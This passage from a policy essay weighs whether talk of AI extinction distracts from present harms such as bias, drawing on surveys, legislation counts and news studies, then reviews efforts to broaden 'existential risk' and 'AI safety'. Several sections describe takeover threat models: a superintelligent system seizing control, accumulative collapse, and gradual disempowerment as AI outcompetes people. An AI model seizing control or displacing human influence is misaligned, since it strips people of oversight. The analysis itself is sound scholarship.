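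Product liability is not much help against bias either. European rules on defective products, which cover software, take effect on 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The damage must be of a kind listed in the directive, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm or the destruction of property, and the preamble says that discrimination alone should not trigger liability. Victims of discrimination have to rely on equality law, where it may be hard to prove what a model did.

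### Who can decide what

| Who | How they define the danger | Who they think must act | What they can do on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Loss of control, attacks using AI, economic disruption | Congress, with power to block training | Delay Anthropic's models and admit evaluators |
| Altman and Brockman | Superintelligence that escapes human control | All frontier companies, through shared limits | Pause OpenAI's training |
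| Sacks | Fears that have become a panic, and rules that favour large companies | Developers, under product liability | Advise the president |
| State attorneys general | A product sold as safe that injures its users | OpenAI, under court orders | Sue and demand evidence |

None of these people speaks for either original camp, though the camps' ideas are easy to recognise in what they say. The existential-risk advocates' definition of the danger has spread further than they could have expected in 2023. Amodei came out of their field and co-wrote one of its founding technical papers. But the advocates have lost some of their authority to company leaders who largely agree with them. Those leaders now decide what the definition requires in practice, and they have rejected the general pause that many advocates wanted.

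AI ethics scholars have lost ownership of the problem in a different way. Like them, the attorneys general focus on harms that have already occurred and insist that developers are responsible for what they sell. But the suits could succeed without changing anything for Kenyan data workers or applicants rejected by biased models. To benefit, ethics scholars would have to persuade prosecutors and judges that these people have been injured too, probably under discrimination and employment law.

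Neither camp has been fully displaced. Courts need expert witnesses, legislators need people to draft definitions, and someone has to do embedded evaluations. Researchers in both camps can do this work, and it gives them real influence over details such as what a test measures. But other people have already decided which harms these researchers will consider, since an expert witness answers lawyers' questions and an evaluator examines the risks in the contract.

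## Does talk of extinction take attention from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources away from harms that are already occurring. People as different as Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made the argument in 2023. Warnings about extinction might reduce public concern about present harms, news coverage of them, legislation against them, funding for research on them or the number of researchers who study them. These are separate causal claims, and some could be true while others are false.

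Every version of the distraction argument compares the actual world with one in which people talked less about extinction. Present harms could gain attention every year and the argument could still be right, if they would otherwise have gained more. Nor would a loss of attention show that the argument is right, since the cause could be unrelated, such as a change of government.

### How one problem could displace another

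The standard sociological source on how problems compete for attention is Hilgartner and Bosk's *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which treats public attention as a scarce resource. The competition takes place in "public arenas" such as legislatures, courts and the news media, each with a limited "carrying capacity". Shaimaa and Bialous (2023), in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, explain that an institution's capacity includes things like airtime, staff and money, while an individual's includes energy and compassion. In this model, the amount of harm a problem does is a poor guide to whether it gets attention. Drama and novelty help, and audiences tire of what they hear too often.

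This gives some reason to expect extinction to get more attention than biased hiring software, which is less dramatic and has been in the news for years. But extinction would not necessarily displace other AI harms. Hilgartner and Bosk describe competition both between rival definitions of one problem and between separate problems, so a newspaper that makes room for an article about rogue AI might drop one about algorithmic bias, or one about housing. Attention in one arena can also increase attention in another, as when a Senate hearing produces news stories and the stories lead to more hearings, so a dramatic warning could increase attention to AI as a whole.

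Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about AI, 40 of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it publishes 200, with 60 on present harms. The share of articles on present harms has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, but their number has risen by half. Whether critics see displacement therefore depends on whether they measure the share or the number of articles.

A definition can also draw attention away from present harms, even if no one becomes less worried about bias. In an example from *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, a university commits to tackling sexual harassment, and its rector then gives priority to whatever falls into that category. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a similar case for AI. If "AI safety" means preventing catastrophic harm from future systems, an institution committed to safety will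 automatically give lower priority to research on present harms and will not consult the people who know most about those harms. This is a thought experiment, but it describes fairly well how a committee could neglect a harm that all its members take seriously.

Critics more often argue that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms through its effects on companies and politicians. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction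 caused it and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find most of the claimed links to extinction talk unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. This is good reason to doubt that extinction talk was needed to attract investment or give executives influence, though it may still have helped companies. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present systems might prioritize removing bias from training data, which could be useless to someone worried about losing control of later systems.

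### Three experiments on public opinion

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through the platform Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

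Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate risks and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome. This wording conflated how likely an outcome was with whether AI could cause it at all, so participants in the second study separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale.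 P values, adjusted for the number of tests, are in brackets; those below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
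| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

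The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, 69 tests at the usual threshold would produce three or four "significant" results by chance.

In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Critics would predict this effect, because they worry less that people will forget about biased software than that it will look minor next to extinction. The third study found a small rise instead. Its unadjusted P value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one is still possible.

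Hoes summarised the finding more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that debate about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

### From a rating scale to a legislature

Participants in the experiments read five headlines and answered at once, so the results cannot show what happens after years of hearing about extinction. By 2024, many people in the control group had presumably already come across the warnings of 2023, so the experiments compared people who had just been reminded of extinction risk with people who hadn't.

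The larger difficulty is that someone can rate extinction, bias and job losses nine out of ten each, but a senator who spends an hour on one bill cannot spend that hour on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms.

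Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, once made the distraction argument. When the experiments came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind over a year earlier. He also doubted the version of the argument about advocacy coalitions and policy, because he had seen the safety and ethics camps benefit from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. His view is informed and he had no obvious reason to offer it, but it rests on his observations rather than a measurement.

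### Grunewald's check in 2023

Grunewald published an early observational test at the end of 2023. It compared attention to present harms before and after that spring, when the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on this test.

In policy, the main evidence against the claim of distraction was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes since the spring. Grunewald counted Britain's AI Safety Summit as some evidence for the claim, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe,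 while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together.

Grunewald also analysed Google searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, using a model that adjusted for general interest in AI. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, fewer for "copyright" and very slightly fewer for "AI ethics". The estimates for the other ten were indistinguishable from zero. Leading AI ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.

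The search model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald admitted was false. It also assumes that general interest in AI drives interest in extinction and not the reverse. If the warnings made people curious about AI, adjusting for general interest would hide part of the benefit to ethics topics. The largest negative result, for "copyright", is weak evidence because the term covers so much besides AI.

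The funding evidence consisted of grants from two foundations. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Foundations decide slowly, so these grants may reflect plans made before that spring. Ford was also already committed to work on present harms. If talk of extinction diverted money from that work, the money would more likely come from donors who were still choosing between present harms and extinction risk.

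Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, disclosed being closer to the safety camp and described each strand of evidence as weak. The conclusion covered only the period up to the time of writing.

### Legislation since then

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but American states have since provided far more evidence, most of it against the distraction argument. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* records 144 new state laws on AI in 2025, up from 99 the year before. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes. California and New York also passed laws on catastrophic risk.

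Proposed bills show a similar balance. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on AI safety and on frontier or foundation models together made up 8.3 percent of the total, compared with 9.6 percent for employment bills alone and another 11.7 percent for bills on automated decisions and high-risk AI.

In 2026 US state legislators gave catastrophic risk more attention, with no obvious loss of attention to other harms. Six more states considered bills on catastrophic risk, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, and one of them, Illinois, passed a law. Legislators in 34 states also introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots and enacted at least a dozen, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 AI laws by 1 July,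 slightly behind the pace of 2025, and 28 more on data centres.

Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which suggested that politicians put present harms first. A year later he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. California kept regulating present harms as well, which suggests that lawmakers have room for both kinds of danger. A law requiring chatbot providers to prevent conversations with minors about sex or self-harm took effect in the same month as SB 53. Newsom then ordered protections against bias in the state's own AI tools, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

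These counts are seriously limited because they give a one-page deepfake ban the same weight as a sweeping discrimination law. Only 28 of the 144 laws of 2025 placed requirements on private companies, and most of those were narrow. MultiState also ranks the two frontier laws among the year's most prominent measures, so their share of legislators' effort may exceed their share of the count. Rules against algorithmic discrimination have struggled, but the Trump administration has attacked them as ideology, not on the grounds that extinction matters more.

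In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight, with 15 hours of testimony, that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so talk of extinction had not crowded out everything else, even soon after the warnings, when that would be expected.

Leach does find that the hearings neglected present harms, but blames promises about AI's benefits rather than talk of extinction. Witnesses promised that AI would cure diseases and help with climate change, and senators repeated the promises with fewer qualifications. Leach writes that this "sidelines the significant current harms of this technology". Senators also accepted that AI was unstoppable and that America had to lead. Even Stuart Russell, who had come to warn them about losing control of AI, put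 the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach is openly critical of the industry. The study also did not compare these hearings with earlier ones, so it cannot measure whether attention moved away from present harms. It does suggest that promised benefits may take more attention from those harms than talk of extinction does.

### Where room really is limited

As expected, displacement is easier to find in small arenas than in state legislatures, where thousands of members can each sponsor a bill. The British summit had four sessions on risk, the European code's final list of four mandatory risks left out discrimination, and Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work.

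The British case comes closest to what critics describe, because a public body with limited staff openly chose one set of harms over another. But it also complicates their argument, because the government created the institute in large part out of fear of losing control of AI, and its original remit included bias. Without that fear, the institute might never have existed to study bias at all. Most of the harms that replaced bias in the remit, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, are also present harms. The European drafters relied on a legal definition, and nothing required them to stop their written list at four items.

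These decisions show that bias lost priority, but talk of extinction is only one possible cause. Such talk probably helped make severity the usual standard for ranking AI's dangers, and bias ranks low by that standard. The distraction argument seems most defensible in this form, which is more about the criteria officials use than the time they spend.

### News coverage, money and researchers

Extinction takes up less of the news than critics tend to imply. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared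 in 7.24 percent, while discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent.

A language model did most of the sorting, with only moderate accuracy. For the categories that Allaham and colleagues kept, it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders identified. If it missed three in ten articles on existential risk, the true share would be about 10 percent, still far below the shares for societal and legal risks. More importantly, the researchers pooled nearly three years of news, so their figures cannot show whether coverage of bias fell when extinction stories surged in 2023. The case for neglect is strongest for environmental damage, whose share was 1.86 percent.

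Comparing news outlets gives a rough test of whether talk of extinction displaces coverage of present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that right-leaning American outlets emphasised AI's potential for mass harm or extinction, but gave misinformation about as much of their coverage as left-leaning outlets did (20.8 against 21.6 percent). In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets gave more space than left-leaning ones to existential risk (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and much less to the environment (0.7 against 2.4 percent). Political preference probably explains the environmental gap better than displacement does, since right-leaning outlets often give environmental problems little space anyway.

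There is more evidence about funding than there was in 2023, but it is not much more informative. Foundations have pledged far larger sums for work on AI's social effects, so a collapse in that funding is implausible. But to show that concern about extinction diverts money from present harms, researchers would need to find donors who considered both causes and track where their money went.

The claim that talk of extinction diverts talent is the most logical version of the argument, but it has the weakest data behind it. A graduate who takes a job in alignment cannot spend the same week auditing hiring software, so the trade-off is real for any one person. But AI ethics loses a researcher only if the graduate would otherwise have worked in it, and someone drawn into AI by fear of extinction might have gone into physics or finance instead. The two fields had almost equal output at major conferences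 between 2020 and 2025, which shows that ethics research did not wither, but not what people in alignment would otherwise have done.

### Do warnings help present causes?

The opposite hypothesis is that warnings of extinction make people take AI's dangers more seriously in general, and so help campaigns against present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's first study directly supports this. Extinction headlines raised participants' estimate of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third study, the rise was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The control group read nothing, so any alarming story about AI might have had the same effect.

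People who think talk of extinction draws attention to present harms often cite Biden's order, which addressed the concerns of both camps. Swoboda and colleagues add that existential risk is broad enough to bring many other dangers into the discussion. But they also argue that ChatGPT, not extinction talk, caused the surge of investment. If ChatGPT also made everyone more interested in AI, interest in ethics and in extinction would have risen together even if neither helped the other. Supporters who use ChatGPT's influence to answer claims of harm therefore have to account for it when they claim a benefit.

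Affiliations matter on both sides. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and Grunewald came from the same side of the dispute. Many of those who allege distraction themselves work in AI ethics and compete for the same attention. Hoes and Gilardi have no such obvious stake, and their data and code are public, which is another reason to give their results the most weight.

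### The reverse charge

If attention is scarce, a focus on present harms could also crowd out preparation for catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial asked for less attention to doomsday as well as more to present harms, and so called for the same kind of displacement it complained about.

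The best example from politics is Newsom's 2024 veto of the catastrophic-risk bill. Newsom objected partly that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. The governor was using a concern about other harms to argue against preparing for catastrophe. But Newsom also cited the burden on California's companies and the danger to innovation, and those reasons might have been enough for a veto. In 2025, Congress passed a law against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, but it has passed none of the recent bills on frontier AI. Such images have sympathetic victims, and laws against them have few powerful opponents, so the contrast doesn't show that one bill took the other's place.

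Some existential-risk advocates complain instead that association with campaigns against bias made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration. The removal of "safety" from the American institute's name is consistent with this. But David Sacks's dismissal of AI fears as a panic did not depend on that association. The experiments cannot settle the matter either. They found that extinction stories don't reduce concern about bias, but this doesn't show whether stories about bias affect concern about extinction.

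Both charges also assume that displacing attention is bad, but whether it is depends on the size of the risks. If the chance of extinction is negligible, any time a legislature spends on it is wasted. If the chance is a few percent, moving some attention from smaller harms would be reasonable, although the people facing those harms would still lose out. Grunewald concluded that the two camps would do better to argue about the risks themselves.

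| Version of the claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction talk lowers public concern about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments find no consistent fall, though one study came close | Moderate evidence against, for brief exposure only |
| It reduces news coverage of present harms | Allaham and colleagues find existential risk in 7.24 percent of articles | Weak evidence against; no comparison over time |
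| It reduces the number of laws on present harms | State laws on AI rose from 99 to 144 in 2025, and 67 of them covered deepfakes | Moderate evidence against a large effect; says little about the laws' quality |
| It pushes present harms off official agendas | The British summit, the British institute and the European code | Good evidence that bias lost its place; weak evidence that extinction talk was the cause |
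| It diverts research money | The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two AI ethics organisations in 2023 | Weak evidence against |
| It diverts researchers | The two fields published almost equal numbers of conference papers | Practically untested |
| Extinction talk helps action on present harms | A rise in perceived immediate risk in one experiment; Biden's order | Weak evidence in favour |
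| Present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe | Newsom's veto in 2024 | Weak evidence in favour, from a single case |

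## Attempts to redefine the problem so that it holds both kinds of harm

If present harms and extinction are parts of the same problem, the people campaigning against each need not compete. Some researchers have therefore tried to widen the meaning of existential risk to include an accumulation of smaller harms, and others have tried to widen the meaning of AI safety. Some campaigners who fear extinction now prefer to talk to the public about jobs and children. All of this is domain expansion, but the proposals start from different problems and would give authority to different people.

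### Many small harms and one shock

Most warnings of extinction describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Climate change is similar, since no single emission matters much but many emissions together may change the climate irreversibly.

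The method comes from systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to the rest. An error in one automated trading program, for example, can set off responses in others, and each response can make the next one larger. Past a certain threshold, the whole system may change abruptly.

Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2040 in which several things have gone wrong, none of which would destroy society by itself. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Criminals break into networks through household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves.

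Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. AI had already made markets unstable, and now they crash. People riot, and the divisions that disinformation has created make it harder to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems grow into failures in hospitals and communication networks. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

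This example connects the two kinds of harm less closely than it appears to. An attack that cuts the power on three continents would be catastrophic under any of the companies' definitions, so the example mostly shows why a weakened society would cope badly with a danger the companies already list. Discriminatory profiling is one of the background conditions, but the blackout, the crash and the wars would happen in much the same way without it.

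Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

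### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no sudden shock. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them, for example by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. These systems also depend on human work, so a government that wants taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, that dependence disappears. People can also steer less effectively, because a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with machines.

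Governments funded by oil revenue give some idea of the result, because they need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Competition would push other governments in the same direction, since a state or company that insisted that humans make its decisions could fall behind its rivals.

A remedy in one area can cause problems in another. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but the state they now rely on for income no longer needs their taxes.

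In the milder version of this future, people stay wealthy but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues treat permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

One of them, David Krueger, had already linked ethical problems to "existential safety" in ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda he wrote with Andrew Critch. They examined what 29 existing lines of technical research might each contribute to human survival. The 2022 paper that Shiri Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, on present-day AI as a factor in existential risk, took up a similar idea. The concept of existential risk has therefore been broadened partly by researchers who study it.

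| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Competition to replace people with AI |
| How the harm grows | The system extends its control to almost everything | Harms in different areas make each other worse | Economies, states and cultures stop needing people |
| Outcome | Sudden extinction or permanent decline | Collapse after a shock | Permanent loss of influence, possibly amid prosperity |
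| Who would gain authority | Central bodies that control advanced AI | Regulators in many sectors who share data | Economists, political scientists, sociologists and others who study institutions |

Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risk through central controls like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies to monitor particular sectors and pool their findings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the banking system as a whole. Such a network would give more authority to people who study elections, labour markets and surveillance, many of them AI ethics scholars.

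Some of the literature on catastrophic risk already uses the wider definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a category for gradual or accumulative loss of control and traces one path from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people being unable to afford basic needs. Much of the remedy would then be to manage how AI enters society and make sure that people can still support themselves, subjects on which machine-learning experts have no special authority.

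### What would count against a slow catastrophe

Theories of slow catastrophe are hard to test because they predict that nothing decisive will happen for a long time. They also depend on how quickly society repairs the damage. In an invented example, society's resilience starts at 100 points, new AI harms remove four points a year, and people repair a tenth of the outstanding damage each year. The damage levels off at 40 points, where repairs equal new harm. If people repair only 3 percent a year, the damage reaches 100 points after about 46 years. A list of harms therefore cannot establish accumulative risk unless somebody also measures the repairs.

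Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes roughly this criticism of both theories. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it, and that they treat people as passive. People have resisted new technology: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock of job losses, while China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI.

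He overstates the omission somewhat. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and calls it an open question when corrective feedback would fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain that protest might fail because AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. But neither theory establishes that resistance would be too weak everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues need to show this because they describe the loss of influence as global and permanent.

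These theories would be harder to defend if countries that use a lot of AI recovered from blackouts, market crashes and political scandals as quickly as before, because that would suggest AI was not wearing down their resilience. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring and computer simulations but leaves the thresholds for dangerous accumulation to later work. Without those thresholds, almost any series of bad events could seem to confirm the hypothesis.

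Gradual disempowerment has a clearer starting point for a test. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour had received around 60 percent of US economic output for over a century. If AI took over most mental work and labour's share did not fall, that would be strong evidence against their theory. A falling share would support its economic claim, but they would still need evidence that governments were becoming less responsive to citizens as a result. The theory would also be weaker if companies that kept people in charge of important decisions did as well as their competitors.

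Warnings can complicate any such test. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval set off by people's expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before the technology exists. It could prevent the outcome people feared. If no catastrophe occurs, the theory may have been wrong or the warning may have worked, so researchers have to check the intermediate steps instead of waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

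### A wider meaning for "safety"

A broader definition of "safety" can include bias and misinformation without the need to show that they lead to collapse. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice often treat the field as if it dealt only with catastrophes.

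They judge a definition by how well it explains what the field's projects have in common and by whether using it would help to reduce harm. On the first standard, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to harms of any size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so it would be odd to count research on only one of them as part of the field.

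The second standard concerns how institutions treat researchers. Under a narrow definition, someone who makes a current model safer must also argue that the method will work on future systems. People who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to add this argument, so only one of two papers with similar experiments could count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

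Proponents of a definition that covers both kinds of harm want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to support safety work that makes no claim about extinction. AI ethics scholars would then gain a place in political discussions of AI safety. Existential-risk researchers would keep their place but lose automatic priority.

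Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give three reasons in *AI Safety for Everyone* against equating AI safety with existential risk: it may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. To find out what safety researchers study, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening.

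They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a model to make mistakes. Other groups covered deliberate attacks on models, poor monitoring and badly specified requirements. Only some of the papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of older fields such as aviation safety.

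The search method partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the usual word for a model that tolerates noisy data. They acknowledge that they also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review still shows that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction. It provides less evidence about AI ethics, because the search terms did not include fairness or discrimination.

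The two broad definitions would therefore give different experts more influence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw mainly on engineering, which favours people who know how to make aircraft and medicines safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that AI safety is simply a branch of engineering, because that would shut out philosophical work and proposals for governing AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later comparison found that safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers, so the boundary between the two fields may be moving.

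### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Campaigners have a more practical reason for widening the problem, because extinction does not seem to bring many people into politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

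Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. The method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

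Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete, immediate risks persuade people better than abstract ones, but their results only partly support this. Mental health is as close to daily life as jobs are, yet it did poorly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality, though inequality is the more immediate problem. Inequality is also the theme closest to the concerns of AI ethics scholars, so the test gives them little reason to think the public prefers their account of the danger.

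The scores are also relative. They show that people preferred a message about jobs to one about extinction, but not that either would persuade anyone to sign a petition. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which is a poor basis for a political movement. And with only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can lower a whole theme's score, as the mental health result shows.

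The campaigners' psychological explanation is more speculative. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives, but admit they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Hoes and Gilardi did find that extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Both results can be true, because a message may worry people without making them act.

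Trippenbach and colleagues, who place themselves in the AI safety community, openly hope that anger over lost jobs and harmed children will lead to laws on testing, independent audits, liability and transparency, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They call this "spillover" and compare it to environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause. They do not assume that it will happen automatically.

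This is domain expansion by existential-risk advocates because they want the public to see job losses, suicides linked to chatbots and extinction as cases of one problem, badly governed AI. They also start from the accepted idea that children need protection and add the less familiar danger later, which Best thought was the easier route.

The campaigners would keep much of the authority over what the harms mean. Trippenbach and colleagues advise communicators to present each harm as evidence that AI needs systemic governance rather than as an isolated grievance. A parent who joins the campaign because of a chatbot may agree with that conclusion but did not choose it.

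### Does a broad category help anyone decide?

Defining AI safety to cover every harm does not settle which harms to address first. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first should prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits. The second should lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which would save an average of 8.2 lives among people now alive. Both count as AI safety under the broad definition, so it does not help the funder choose. The broad definition also would not have prevented officials from leaving bias off their lists in 2025, because they would still have had to decide what to test.

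Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a definition should not settle priorities. Work on catastrophes should still come first if it prevents the most harm, but its supporters have to show that it does, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect these supporters can't. They also say their own category leaves out questions about legitimate power, the value of transparency for its own sake, and justice for people AI has already harmed.

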